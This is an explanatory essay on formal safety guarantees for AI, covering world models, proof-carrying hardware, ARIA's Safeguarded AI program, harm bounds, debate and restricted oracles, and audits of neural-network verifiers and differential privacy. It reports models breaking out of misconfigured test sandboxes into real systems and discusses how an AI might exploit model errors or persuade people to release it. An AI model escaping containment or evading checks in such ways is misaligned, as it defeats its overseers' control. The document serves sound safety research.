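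Dalrymple and colleagues also show how errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is 1/1,000 and about 99.9% if ε is 1/1,000,000.

It is hard to know ε. An engineer could estimate it from ordinary operation, but an AI that searches for plans will tend to favor those whose risks the model underestimates. Random testing of classifiers misses adversarial examples for the same reason.

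Specifications have a similar problem, because a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop tracking it once a capable AI optimizes for that measure. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat a specification that captures everything people want as the most ambitious kind. They expect more limited specifications to be useful much sooner, such as a requirement that nobody can log into a machine without the right credentials.

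### Hardware that runs only proven programs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building guarantees into the hardware. Each program would carry a formal proof that it meets its specification, and chips would run only programs with valid proofs. Finding such a proof may be extremely hard, but checking it is easy. One proof checker for mathematics is about 300 lines of code. An AI could therefore write both the program and the proof, and no one would need to trust the AI.

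The same idea would extend to drones, DNA synthesis machines and chip factories. Secure hardware would check each action against a set of rules and allow it only if it complied. Higher-level rules would control who could change these rules. Governments would have to require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to take part.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible. They add that a computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is true of a formal model of the computer, since checking every state would either prove the property or find a violation. But an attacker can act on the physical computer in ways the model leaves out.

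Tegmark and Omohundro list closing the gap between a physical device and its mathematical description among the open problems. Engineers would need limits on the size of that gap, sensors they can trust, and ideally a proof that the device would detect every physically possible form of tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that most deployed programs will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Their plan therefore needs AI that can turn what a network has learned into ordinary code.

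### The UK's Safeguarded AI program

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is spending £59 million on a program that grew out of these ideas, according to the program's website, *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple was the program's first director. The original plan from early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

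The program has since narrowed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so fast that there was little point in funding a separate team to develop the machine learning. ARIA later cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity. Ammann, who now directs the program, adds in the updated plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program is due to end in late 2027.

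ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can make it practical to prove software correct. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), reports that verifying seL4, the 9,300-line core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. It also cites a benchmark in which language models wrote provably correct code for 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny and 27% in Lean.

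The call acknowledges that even with a proof, the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may miss a real method of attack, and the hardware and software that the proof assumes will work may fail. It therefore proposes to have an independent team attack each system, and to give that team full access to the development process.

It also limits its claims to attacks that work by sending data to a computer. It excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit misconfigured systems, compromise suppliers or extract secrets through physical side channels such as power use. ARIA estimates that the attacks in scope cause 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so preventing all of them would still leave most of that cost.

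### A bound on the probability of harm

Writing an accurate world model by hand may be impossible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead considers a system that keeps many theories about the world and uses data to update how probable each one is. Before the AI acts, the system calculates a cautious upper bound on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

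For each theory, the system multiplies the theory's current probability by the probability of harm that the theory predicts. It picks the theory with the highest product and uses that theory's harm prediction as the limit. Suppose an AI proposes opening a dam gate, and the system has three theories about the river:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
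| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

Theory B has the highest product, so the limit is 50%. Averaging the predictions would give only 6.7%. If the operator accepts a risk of up to 10%, the average would allow the action and the cautious rule would block it.

The limit holds if A or B is true but fails if C is true, because the real risk is then 90%. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures eventually stop, because the true theory becomes so probable as data accumulate that the limit is never again below the real risk. The theorem gives no general figure for how much data this takes, so an operator can't use it alone to tell whether today's limit is valid.

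The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list and starts with a probability above zero. If the true theory is missing, the system settles on whichever theories fit the data best. Such a theory could predict ordinary river levels almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about a rare flood.

The theorem also assumes that every observation is an independent sample from the same source. An AI that changes the river changes its own future data, so its observations are not independent. Bengio and colleagues treat dependent data separately, with limits that hold only with a certain probability. Their method also requires data that carry information about harm, which they leave to future work, and enough computing power to estimate the theories' probabilities. They note that an agent might tamper with the record to hide harm.

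### Debates and restricted answers

Other guarantees concern human supervision. In an AI debate, two AI systems argue about a question too hard for the human judge to settle alone. They break the main claim into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can check. A dishonest debater can exploit this by building an argument so large that the honest debater can't find the flaw with a realistic amount of computation.

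Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a debate format in 2025 that addresses this problem. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable. Roughly, an argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the main one. An argument that needs 100 independent claims to be true is not stable, because lowering the probability of each claim from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to about 37%.

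The judge must also be right about the points that end the debate. The theorem shows only that an honest debater can win, so developers would still need a way to train one.

An older approach restricts what an AI can communicate. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) studies an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. It assumes this isolation is perfect, but that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the AI. One solution lets the AI choose only from a short list of answers that people believe are safe. With eight answers, each reply carries at most three bits of information, too little for a persuasive speech. The safety argument fails if someone puts a harmful answer on the list or if the AI has another way to affect the outside world.

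### Where each guarantee could fail

Each of these assumptions resembles one that has already failed in a certified classifier or a related system.

| Proposal | Assumption | Who or what could violate it | Closest failure in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed Safe AI | The world model covers every relevant effect | An unforeseen event, or an AI whose plan exploits an error in the model | The Shadow Attack, which makes changes outside the certified set |
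| Guaranteed Safe AI | The specification rules out everything unacceptable | An AI that meets the wording but not the intention | Edited digits that people read differently while the certified label stays the same |
| Provably safe systems | Devices behave as their formal models describe | Someone with physical access, or a hardware fault | Networks that behave differently when a computer adds numbers in another order |
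| Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity projects | Attackers use only methods within the threat model | A dishonest supplier, or an employee who makes a mistake | Adversarial clothes, which are larger than the patches that defenders usually certify |
| Harm bound | The true theory is on the list, and the observations are independent | An agent that changes its environment, or someone who alters the data | Deletion requests that depend on the published model |
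| Debate | The argument is stable, and the judge is right about the final points | A debater that exploits the judge's mistakes | Plain-language jailbreaks, which have no fragile suffix for SmoothLLM to disrupt |
| Restricted answers | The AI has no other channel, and every permitted answer is safe | A misconfigured network, or a careless choice of answers | Untrusted text that passes between CaMeL agents as a trusted request |

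Comparing world models with norm balls helps identify assumptions to check, but it gives little indication of how likely each one is to fail. A norm ball is small and precisely defined. Anyone can measure whether an altered image is inside it, and researchers can attack the same classifier thousands of times. A world model may cover a power grid or a city, and nobody can list all the situations it leaves out, so an accident may be the first sign of an error.

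Some of the differences favor the newer proposals. Defenders often choose a norm ball because it is easy to analyze, whereas a world model is at least meant to describe reality. Dalrymple and colleagues also want to compare the world model's predictions with events while the AI is running and switch to a simpler backup system if they don't match. Image certificates include no such check. However, a capable AI might search for flaws in its world model, whereas an image classifier doesn't look for flaws in its certificate.

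### What the critics say

The best-known critics of these proposals support formal verification as one tool among several but think its advocates promise too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, objects that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verifiers can usefully handle. Treating its floating-point numbers as real numbers would simplify the task but make the conclusions irrelevant.

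This is a strong objection to verifying the AI itself, but neither proposal depends on doing so. Dalrymple and colleagues require a guarantee about the system's behavior, which the verifier can provide by checking each output, even if nobody understands the network that produced it. The objection still applies to any neural network inside the verified part, such as one that interprets camera images or classifies outcomes as harmful or harmless.

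Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone has to show that the model matches reality. Other critics develop this point, arguing that proofs apply to symbols rather than physical things, and that the most serious threats involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail. Engineers have verified software for spacecraft and cars, but those proofs don't guarantee a safe landing or a journey without a crash.

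Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit. Supporters add that a sound model doesn't need complete data. If the goal is to keep a temperature below 50 degrees, for example, the model only has to be right that the temperature will stay below 50, and doesn't have to predict the exact value.

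The reply works well where scientists can establish such limits, as in parts of engineering, but it is much weaker for human behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to prevent them. That doesn't follow, because the defender's model has to be right about every plan the AI might try, while an attacker needs only one that works. It may also be impossible to inspect the AI's own understanding of people, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that accuracy and interpretability may conflict here.

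The argument about DNA synthesis shows how the scope of a guarantee can change during a debate. Tegmark and Omohundro described synthesis machines that would run only with a proof of safety, and software that would design only what was provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Supporters answer that a machine could simply check each order against a list of expert-approved sequences.

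That answer is convincing, but it defends a smaller claim. The proof would show that the machine follows the list, while we would still have to assume that everything on the list is biologically safe. Dalrymple and colleagues' example requires more, because the system must reject any sequence that could help produce a pathogen or a toxin.

Critics also doubt that AI will help in time with the hardest parts of the work, world models and specifications. They grant that it is likely to help find proofs, and the results in ARIA's call support this, but they expect major help with the harder parts only from a superintelligent AI, which would come too late. Their doubt is reasonable, because no proof checker can verify that an AI has described the right thing. Ammann makes the related point that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around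 them.

A further objection, which still holds, is that a buyer can check a proof without knowing whether it describes the machine they have. Supporters suggest using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but this requires trust in the hardware. The problem is a broader form of the gap between theoretical and practical soundness, and Ammann lists it among those the program still has to solve.

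The critics have the stronger case on incentives, the subject of Hatfield-Dodds's last argument. Developers could limit themselves to verified tools, but ordinary machine learning may outperform those tools, and anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that hardware everywhere should run only proven programs. That could work only with near-universal cooperation, and the UK program no longer counts on such agreement coming in time. ARIA says that events have disproved its earlier hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

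### Cryptography

Tegmark and Omohundro rely on cryptography to decide which instructions a secure device should accept. One common tool is a digital signature, which shows that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Someone who could forge signatures might be able to replace a device's safety rules without invalidating the proof that the device follows its rules.

Cryptographers typically prove that breaking such a scheme would require solving a certain mathematical problem, and then assume that the problem is hard. The scheme's security is therefore generally not a theorem in the sense Tegmark and Omohundro's argument needs. A more capable AI can't make a false statement true, but it may find a better way to solve the problem.

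Two years of expert review failed to uncover a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers and a candidate for a US standard. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model worked for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the report.

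Halving a key's strength makes an attack far more than twice as easy. If breaking a scheme takes 2¹²⁸ steps, halving the exponent cuts this to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

The review process caught HAWK's weakness before anyone deployed it, and one failed candidate doesn't show that established schemes are unsafe. But a safety guarantee for advanced AI has to hold while AI systems get better at this kind of mathematics. Two years without a successful attack is weaker evidence of security if future attackers will be much more capable.

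Checking a proof doesn't require cryptography, since a proof is valid no matter who supplies it. A designer can therefore reduce the risk by using signatures only where there is no alternative, such as for authorizing changes to the rules.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a protected area meant to keep programs and data secret even from the computer's owner. It can also give outsiders evidence of which program is running. Tegmark and Omohundro cite one such technology, Intel's SGX, as an example of existing secure hardware.

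In 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, a set of physical attacks on protected areas in Intel and AMD processors, including Intel's SGX. With physical access to a server, the researchers could extract secret keys that the hardware was supposed to protect. The manufacturers had excluded such attacks from their threat models, so their stated guarantees remained true.

Leaving physical access out of the threat model can make sense for a company that rents computers in a well-guarded data center and trusts the operator not to open them. It makes much less sense when the hardware is supposed to enforce safety rules on AI developers. The most important attacker is then the developer, who may own the building, employ the technicians and have months to work on the machine.

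Physical effects can also defeat verified software without anyone extracting a key. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of the underlying hardware. They favor building systems from simple components with physics-based proofs, including a guarantee that each component reveals tampering. This approach remains a research goal.

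### Isolation

Dalrymple and colleagues' framework can work with different methods of containing an AI, but it always needs some containment. Its core feature is that the AI can't act on the world directly, because the verifier has to approve every output. If the AI has another connection to the outside, it could cause harm through that connection even if the verifier rejects every dangerous output it receives.

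In September 2026, Anthropic described cybersecurity tests that were meant to run in isolation but had internet access because of a misconfiguration. Its models, which had been told they were in a simulation, broke into real outside systems. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also states that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

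These tests show that isolation can fail through an ordinary mistake, without an AI having to discover a new method of escape. They don't refute a proof of containment, because they had none. A proof about the isolation software would help only if it also covered how engineers had set up the network, and ARIA's call for proposals leaves misconfiguration out of scope.

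## How can verifiers be audited?

All of these guarantees depend on a verifier, which is a program and can contain bugs. Auditing a verifier by comparing its answers with the right ones is usually impossible, because nobody knows the right answers for most networks.

A verifier that finds a property false can supply a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network on it, but it usually supplies nothing to check when it declares a property proved. In the main track of the 2026 verification competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, received credit for 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. The organizers ran the networks on the counterexamples but, according to Ladner and colleagues, counted a proof as correct unless another tool produced a valid counterexample.

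One set of 200 properties concerned small vision transformers. ACT, a tool that finished tenth overall, reported that it had proved all 200 and received full marks. α,β-CROWN proved only 123, and no tool found a counterexample to any of the 200. The competition had no way to determine whether ACT is unusually good at these networks or some of its proofs are false.

### Tests with hidden counterexamples

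One way to audit a verifier is to test it on problems whose answers are known in advance. *SoundnessBench* (2024) introduces networks with planted counterexamples that ordinary attack programs rarely find. If a verifier claims to have proved a property that has a planted counterexample, it is wrong. The test exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou. The verifiers also failed to find most of the planted counterexamples, so in an ordinary contest they would often have missed another tool's false proof.

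The α,β-CROWN team entered a 60-question version of the benchmark in the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and the runner-up, Vibecheck, found 39, while no other tool found more than 14. The counterexamples were no longer well hidden from the best tools. Developers can also tune a tool to a published test, so a benchmark like this needs to be replaced regularly.

Edoardo Manino, first author on the NeuroCodeBench 2.0 paper, contributed another test with known answers. It turns 100 logic puzzles into small networks. Each puzzle sets conditions on true-or-false variables, and the network's property is false exactly when the puzzle has a solution, which half of them do. Four tools answered all 100 correctly.

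### Tests that are robust by construction

A verifier can also make the opposite mistake and reject a robust network. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriStress-GT, which generates test cases that are hard to verify but robust by design.

One design uses pairs of units that can't both be off. Suppose one unit receives 0.5 + x and the other 0.5 − x, where x is between −1 and 1. Each value can range from −0.5 to 1.5, so a verifier that considers the units separately has to allow for both being off. But the two values always add up to 1, so the larger is at least 0.5. If the correct class's score is that larger value and every other class scores 0, the label can't change.

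Troxell and colleagues gave five verifiers 225 questions, all with the answer "robust":

| Verifier | "Robust" (correct) | "Not robust" (wrong) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

They attribute many wrong answers to numerical tolerances, the small errors that a tool ignores. Some of the wrong answers occurred when they set the radius to 99.9% of the largest radius at which the network was robust.

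The "ground truth" answers are not fully certain. For 31 questions, the researchers calculated the exact radius with a mixed-integer program, and nearly all solvers for such programs use floating-point arithmetic, which can introduce rounding errors. For another 22, they searched numerically for a decision boundary inside the ball from 50 random starting points and kept the question if they found none, which is good evidence of robustness but not a proof.

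These 225 questions also can't reveal a false proof, since a program that always answered "robust" would get every one right. Troxell and colleagues found a more serious bug when they tested separate questions with a radius slightly too large for the network to be robust. Suppose a classifier labels a picture as a cat, and the verifier has to check whether a permitted change could turn the label into dog and then whether one could turn it into fox. The faulty verifier could report only the result of the last check. If the label could change to dog but not to fox, it would wrongly report that the label was robust.

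The bug appeared only when a certain preliminary step was switched on and the alternatives came in a particular order. The developers have since fixed it. A test with known answers can find such a bug only if it includes the right combination of features, so passing one is weak evidence that features it doesn't exercise work correctly.

### Penalties in the competition

The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer, takes away 150 for a wrong one and gives nothing for "unknown". Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the same scoring for 2025 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. On a set of sentence classifiers in 2026, NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for 963 correct answers but lost 12,900 for 86 wrong ones, so its score for that set was zero.

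Even so, the scoring can reward guessing. A tool that reports a property as proved without a proof gains points on average if its chance of being caught is below 1 in 16. SobolBox, for example, looks for violations by sampling and optimization, and its developer describes its "proved" answers as unsound. SobolBox still received credit for 204 proofs in the main track. On two sets of questions, it tied with α,β-CROWN for full marks.

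The organizers changed the rules for counterexamples in 2026. Earlier contests had allowed a counterexample to break the specification's limits by a small tolerance, which effectively enlarged the certified set. For example, the earlier linear classifier has a true radius of 1, so it is robust at a distance of 0.9995. But with an input tolerance of 0.001, a point at distance 1.0003 would count as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both answers would be correct under the rules.

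The input must now meet the specification exactly, but the output still has a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ to allow for rounding differences. A counterexample that needs this tolerance earns full points, but the organizers don't use it to penalize a tool that declared the property proved.

This compromise still allows contradictory answers. On 50 questions about a cruise-control system, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 + 17 is more than 50, both answers must have received full points on at least one question, presumably because of the output tolerance.

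### Which tools gave wrong answers?

Ladner and colleagues' totals combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples. A false proof could lead someone to deploy an unsafe network, whereas an invalid counterexample is easy to detect. The results for individual sets of questions sometimes reveal which kind of failure occurred.

| Tool | Kind of tool | Penalties | What the results indicate |
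|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | Early prototype | 955 | Mostly invalid counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | Established | 94 | Unclear: 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | Established | 58 | Unclear: 54 on sentence classifiers |
| SuperSimple | Deliberately minimal baseline | 14 | Unclear: all on the logic puzzles |
| ACT | Testing and verification framework | 10 | At least 2 invalid counterexamples |
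| SobolBox | Sampling tool | 2 | Probably false proofs |
| CORA | Established | 1 | Unclear: on a logic puzzle |
| α,β-CROWN | Established | 1 | Unclear: on SoundnessBench |

Agate's developer says that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples, and the results fit this, since Agate received credit for none of them. On a set of questions about aircraft collision avoidance, other tools had found counterexamples to 47 properties, and ACT received credit for 46 of them. At most one of ACT's three penalties there could therefore concern a false property, so at least two must have been for invalid counterexamples to true properties.

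Agate accounts for 84% of all penalties, so we can infer little about verifiers in general from the total. A tool's maturity doesn't explain the rest. NeuralSAT and nnenum are established tools, but they had 152 penalties between them. The five tools with none were PyRAT, NNV, n2v, Bright and Vibecheck. n2v was a newcomer and Bright was still in development. Vibecheck's creators had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it came second overall.

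A clean record is weak evidence that a verifier is sound, because a false proof is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample. Tools that share code can also share bugs, and SuperSimple, for instance, uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN.

When two verifiers disagree about a property, *DelBugV* (2023) describes how to find the faulty one by running the network on the claimed counterexample. If the counterexample does violate the property, the verifier that declared the property proved is wrong; otherwise, the verifier that produced the counterexample is. The paper aims to reproduce the error on a smaller network, where developers can trace it more easily.

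### Comparing bounds with actual runs

An auditor can also check a verifier without a known answer or a second verifier, by running the network on many permitted inputs and looking for any unit whose value falls outside the verifier's bounds. Sound bounds must hold for every permitted input, so one such value shows that the bounds are unsound. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT includes a check of this kind, which Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui described in 2026.

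In the earlier example, a unit computed 2a − b, with a and b between 0 and 1, so the correct limits were −1 and 2. If a programmer used b's lower limit instead of its upper limit to calculate the unit's lower limit, the result would be 0 instead of −1. An input with a = 0.2 and b = 0.9 would expose the error by giving −0.5, which is below 0, as would about a quarter of random inputs. The check also identifies the faulty unit, whereas a wrong final answer could come from anywhere in the program.

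Small errors are much harder to catch. If the calculated limit were −0.99 instead of −1, only about 1 random sample in 40,000 would fall below it. With thousands of input values instead of two, the worst combination may almost never occur by chance. The check also misses mistakes made after the bounds are calculated, such as reporting only the last alternative. It doesn't test counterexamples either, which may be why ACT still submitted invalid ones.

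### Proving the bounding rules

Researchers can also prove that the rules for calculating bounds are sound. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) presents a small programming language for writing these rules and a tool that checks them automatically. To test the tool, the researchers planted bugs in the rules of existing certifiers, for example by replacing a plus with a minus or an upper bound with a lower bound. The tool detected unsoundness in every type of operation they tested, and usually took less than a second for the simplest ones.

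ProveSound, the method in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), works on rules written in the same language. If its proof attempt fails, it returns a specific network for which the rule gives wrong bounds. A successful proof covers all networks up to a chosen size, which random testing can't do. But the proof applies only to the rule as written in this language, so a verifier that implements the rule separately in its own code could still contain a mistake.

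### A certifier with verified code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, proved a certifier's actual code correct. They based the certifier on GloRo, whose original implementation had three exploitable flaws.

The first flaw was in the calculation of Lipschitz constants, which could come out far too small for networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an MNIST network with no special robustness and shifted the scale of its weights from one layer to the next, which left its behavior essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

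The second flaw was that the certifier declared an answer robust at any radius if every class had the same score. An input with tied scores is on the decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. An attacker who knew the weights could search for such an input, and the researchers confirmed this on three image collections. The third flaw was that the certifier rounded the Lipschitz constants of networks with extremely small weights to zero, which made the certified radius infinite.

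The first two flaws were ordinary programming mistakes, which a proof on paper can't rule out. Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote their certifier in the verification language Dafny. The programmer states what the code must achieve, and Dafny checks that it does so for every input. Their specification lets the certifier answer "certified" only if no input within the chosen distance gets a different label. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own.

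Users still have to trust Dafny, the automated solver behind it, and the specification. The specification describes a network in exact arithmetic, which is why Murray could still obtain false certificates. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks. Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it.

### Verifying one part of a larger tool

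Most verifiers are too large to prove correct as a whole. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine in the VERAPAK Neural Network Verifier*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) prove one critical part correct. VERAPAK's partitioning engine divides a set of inputs into smaller boxes. VERAPAK passes each box to another verifier and divides the box again if the result is "unknown". In the paper's example, it cuts a rectangle of 10 by 8 into 16 boxes of 2.5 by 2. If a bug lost one of them, VERAPAK could declare the whole rectangle safe after checking only 15 boxes.

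Davis and colleagues used Dafny to prove that the boxes always cover the original region without overlapping, and that the process eventually stops. The proof holds whichever outside verifier VERAPAK uses, because it allows for any answer at any time. But VERAPAK's overall result is sound only if that verifier is sound too.

The proof is also about a model of the program that uses real numbers, while VERAPAK itself is written in Python and uses floating point. Rounding can leave some inputs uncovered. For example, dividing the range from 0 to 1 into three parts with three significant digits makes each part 0.333 wide, so the last one ends at 0.999 and nothing covers the inputs between 0.999 and 1. In ordinary floating point, any such gap would be far smaller, but the proof doesn't rule it out. Davis and colleagues address the difference by generating many valid test cases and checking the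 Python program's results against the properties they proved. This can find mismatches but can't show that none remain.

### Verifiers that supply their own proofs

A verifier can instead record its reasoning so that a separate, simpler program can check it. For example, to prove that the pair of units from VeriStress-GT are never both off, the verifier assumes that they are, which means 0.5 + x ≤ 0 and 0.5 − x ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 1 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The verifier may need a long search to find which conditions to combine, but the checker only has to do the addition.

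With such a record, users no longer need to trust the verifier's search. A bug may stop the verifier from finding a proof, but the checker will reject a false one. Davis and colleagues describe such a checker for Marabou, and other researchers verified the checker with Imandra, an automated reasoning system. This approach checks each answer after the verifier has run, whereas the VERAPAK proof covers every run in advance.

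Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Requiring proofs would settle the question of ACT's 200 vision-transformer proofs and stop SobolBox from earning points for proofs it doesn't have. The competition would also depend much less on rival tools finding counterexamples. But a complete proof has to cover every case the verifier considered, so proofs for difficult questions could become very long.

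Users would still have to trust the checker. As with an exact solver, they would also have to trust the translation of the network and its specification into mathematical conditions, including how it treats rounding.

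## How can assumptions about attackers and the world be audited?

No verifier can establish that attackers stay inside the threat model or that the world behaves as the world model describes. These are empirical assumptions, which evidence can support or refute but not prove. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that observation can show a system to be insecure, but can't show that an arbitrary system is secure. Even after a thousand attacks have failed, the next one could succeed.

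Failed attacks still count as support, especially if people tried hard. *The HACMS program*, a paper on a US military research program in formal verification, describes an example. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and its developers had proved that it translates correctly. In 2011, John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various compilers, including CompCert, after testing them on randomly generated programs. CompCert's bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware, so they refuted two assumptions. Six years of processor time turned up no errors in the verified part, which is strong support for the proof.

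A useful test needs a condition stated precisely enough that an observation could show it to be false. "Nobody in the warehouse moves faster than 2 meters per second" qualifies because one recorded sprint would refute it, while "The warehouse is suitable for robots" is too vague. The person who looks for that sprint should be independent of the robot's manufacturer, which has a reason not to find it. It also helps to set predictions in advance, as Pratap and colleagues did in their audit of language-model defenses.

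### How an attack measures privacy loss

Researchers have the most experience with such tests in differential privacy, where they regularly attack systems that have proven guarantees. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any one record barely changes the probability of any result. Formally, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set E of possible models,

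Pr[model trained on D is in E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[model trained on D′ is in E] + δ,

where ε limits the privacy loss and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

To audit this guarantee, the auditor trains many models with a particular record and many without it. An attacker then guesses, for each model, whether the record was in its training data. The hit rate is the share of models trained with the record for which the attacker says yes, and the false alarm rate is the same share for the other models. If E is the set of models for which the attacker says yes, the formula becomes

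ε ≥ ln((hit rate − δ) / false alarm rate).

For example, a hit rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5% mean that ε is at least ln 4, or about 1.39, if δ is negligible. The attack thus gives a lower limit on the privacy loss, which can be compared with the upper limit from the proof. If the lower limit is above the upper one, either the proof is wrong or the software doesn't do what the proof describes.

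### An error behind a claimed guarantee

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a training method called Backpropagation Clipping, whose published code produced an MNIST classifier with 98.9% accuracy and a claimed ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on the standard training set and another 100,000 on the same set plus one deliberately mislabeled digit. The attacker guessed that a model had seen the extra digit if its loss (a measure of error) on that digit was below 2.64.

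The attacker raised 174 false alarms. At the claimed ε of 0.21, e^ε is about 1.23, so the guarantee would allow roughly 216 hits, but the attacker made 4,922. After allowing generously for chance, the researchers concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

The cause was a mistake in the code. Differential privacy requires noise proportional to the most that one record can change a model update. Backpropagation Clipping limits each record's contribution after dividing by the size of the batch, the group of records processed together. The code treated the limit as if it applied before that division, so it divided by the batch size a second time, which made the noise 4,096 times too small for a batch of 4,096 records. The developers acknowledged the error and began to correct it, but the classifier is much less accurate with the right amount of noise.

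Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models, which take about eight hours to train on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence. They picked the extra digit after trying 25 candidates, then trained new models for the final test so that this choice wouldn't bias the result. They point out that a failed attack would not have confirmed the guarantee, because the guarantee covers every possible record.

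### Batches that don't match the proof

An audit can also show that the proof describes a different training procedure from the one in use. DP-SGD, the standard private training method, processes the data in batches and adds noise to each update. The usual proof assumes Poisson sampling, in which every record has the same independent chance of entering each batch, so a record might appear twice or not at all during one pass through the data. In practice, developers often shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches, which is faster, and every record then appears exactly once. They commonly still report the privacy figures for Poisson sampling, but *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that shuffling can give substantially weaker privacy.

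*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) compared the claimed limit on privacy loss with the measured loss for 101 combinations of settings from two papers on private image and language models. The measured loss was well above the limit in about two-thirds of them. The largest gap was on a language task, where the claimed ε was 3.00 and the measured ε was 12.73. Because ε is an exponent, that gap raises the ratio of hits to false alarms from about 20 to about 340,000.

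These figures assume an attacker who controls every record's contribution to training, which would ruin the model. Annamalai and colleagues reply that differential privacy is supposed to hold against the most powerful attacker. When they also tried an attacker who controlled only the record in question, the measured privacy loss was below the claimed limit in every setting, even though training still used shuffling.

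The measured ε also depended on batch size. Against an attacker of intermediate strength, a small network with a claimed ε of 1.0 had a measured ε of 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. An auditor who tested only the larger batches would have approved a procedure that the proof doesn't cover.

One repair is to change the training to match the proof. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, found a practical way to use Poisson sampling in large training jobs. According to *Counting on Dummies* (2026), recent private language models use a variant that trims or pads each batch to a fixed size and has its own privacy proof.

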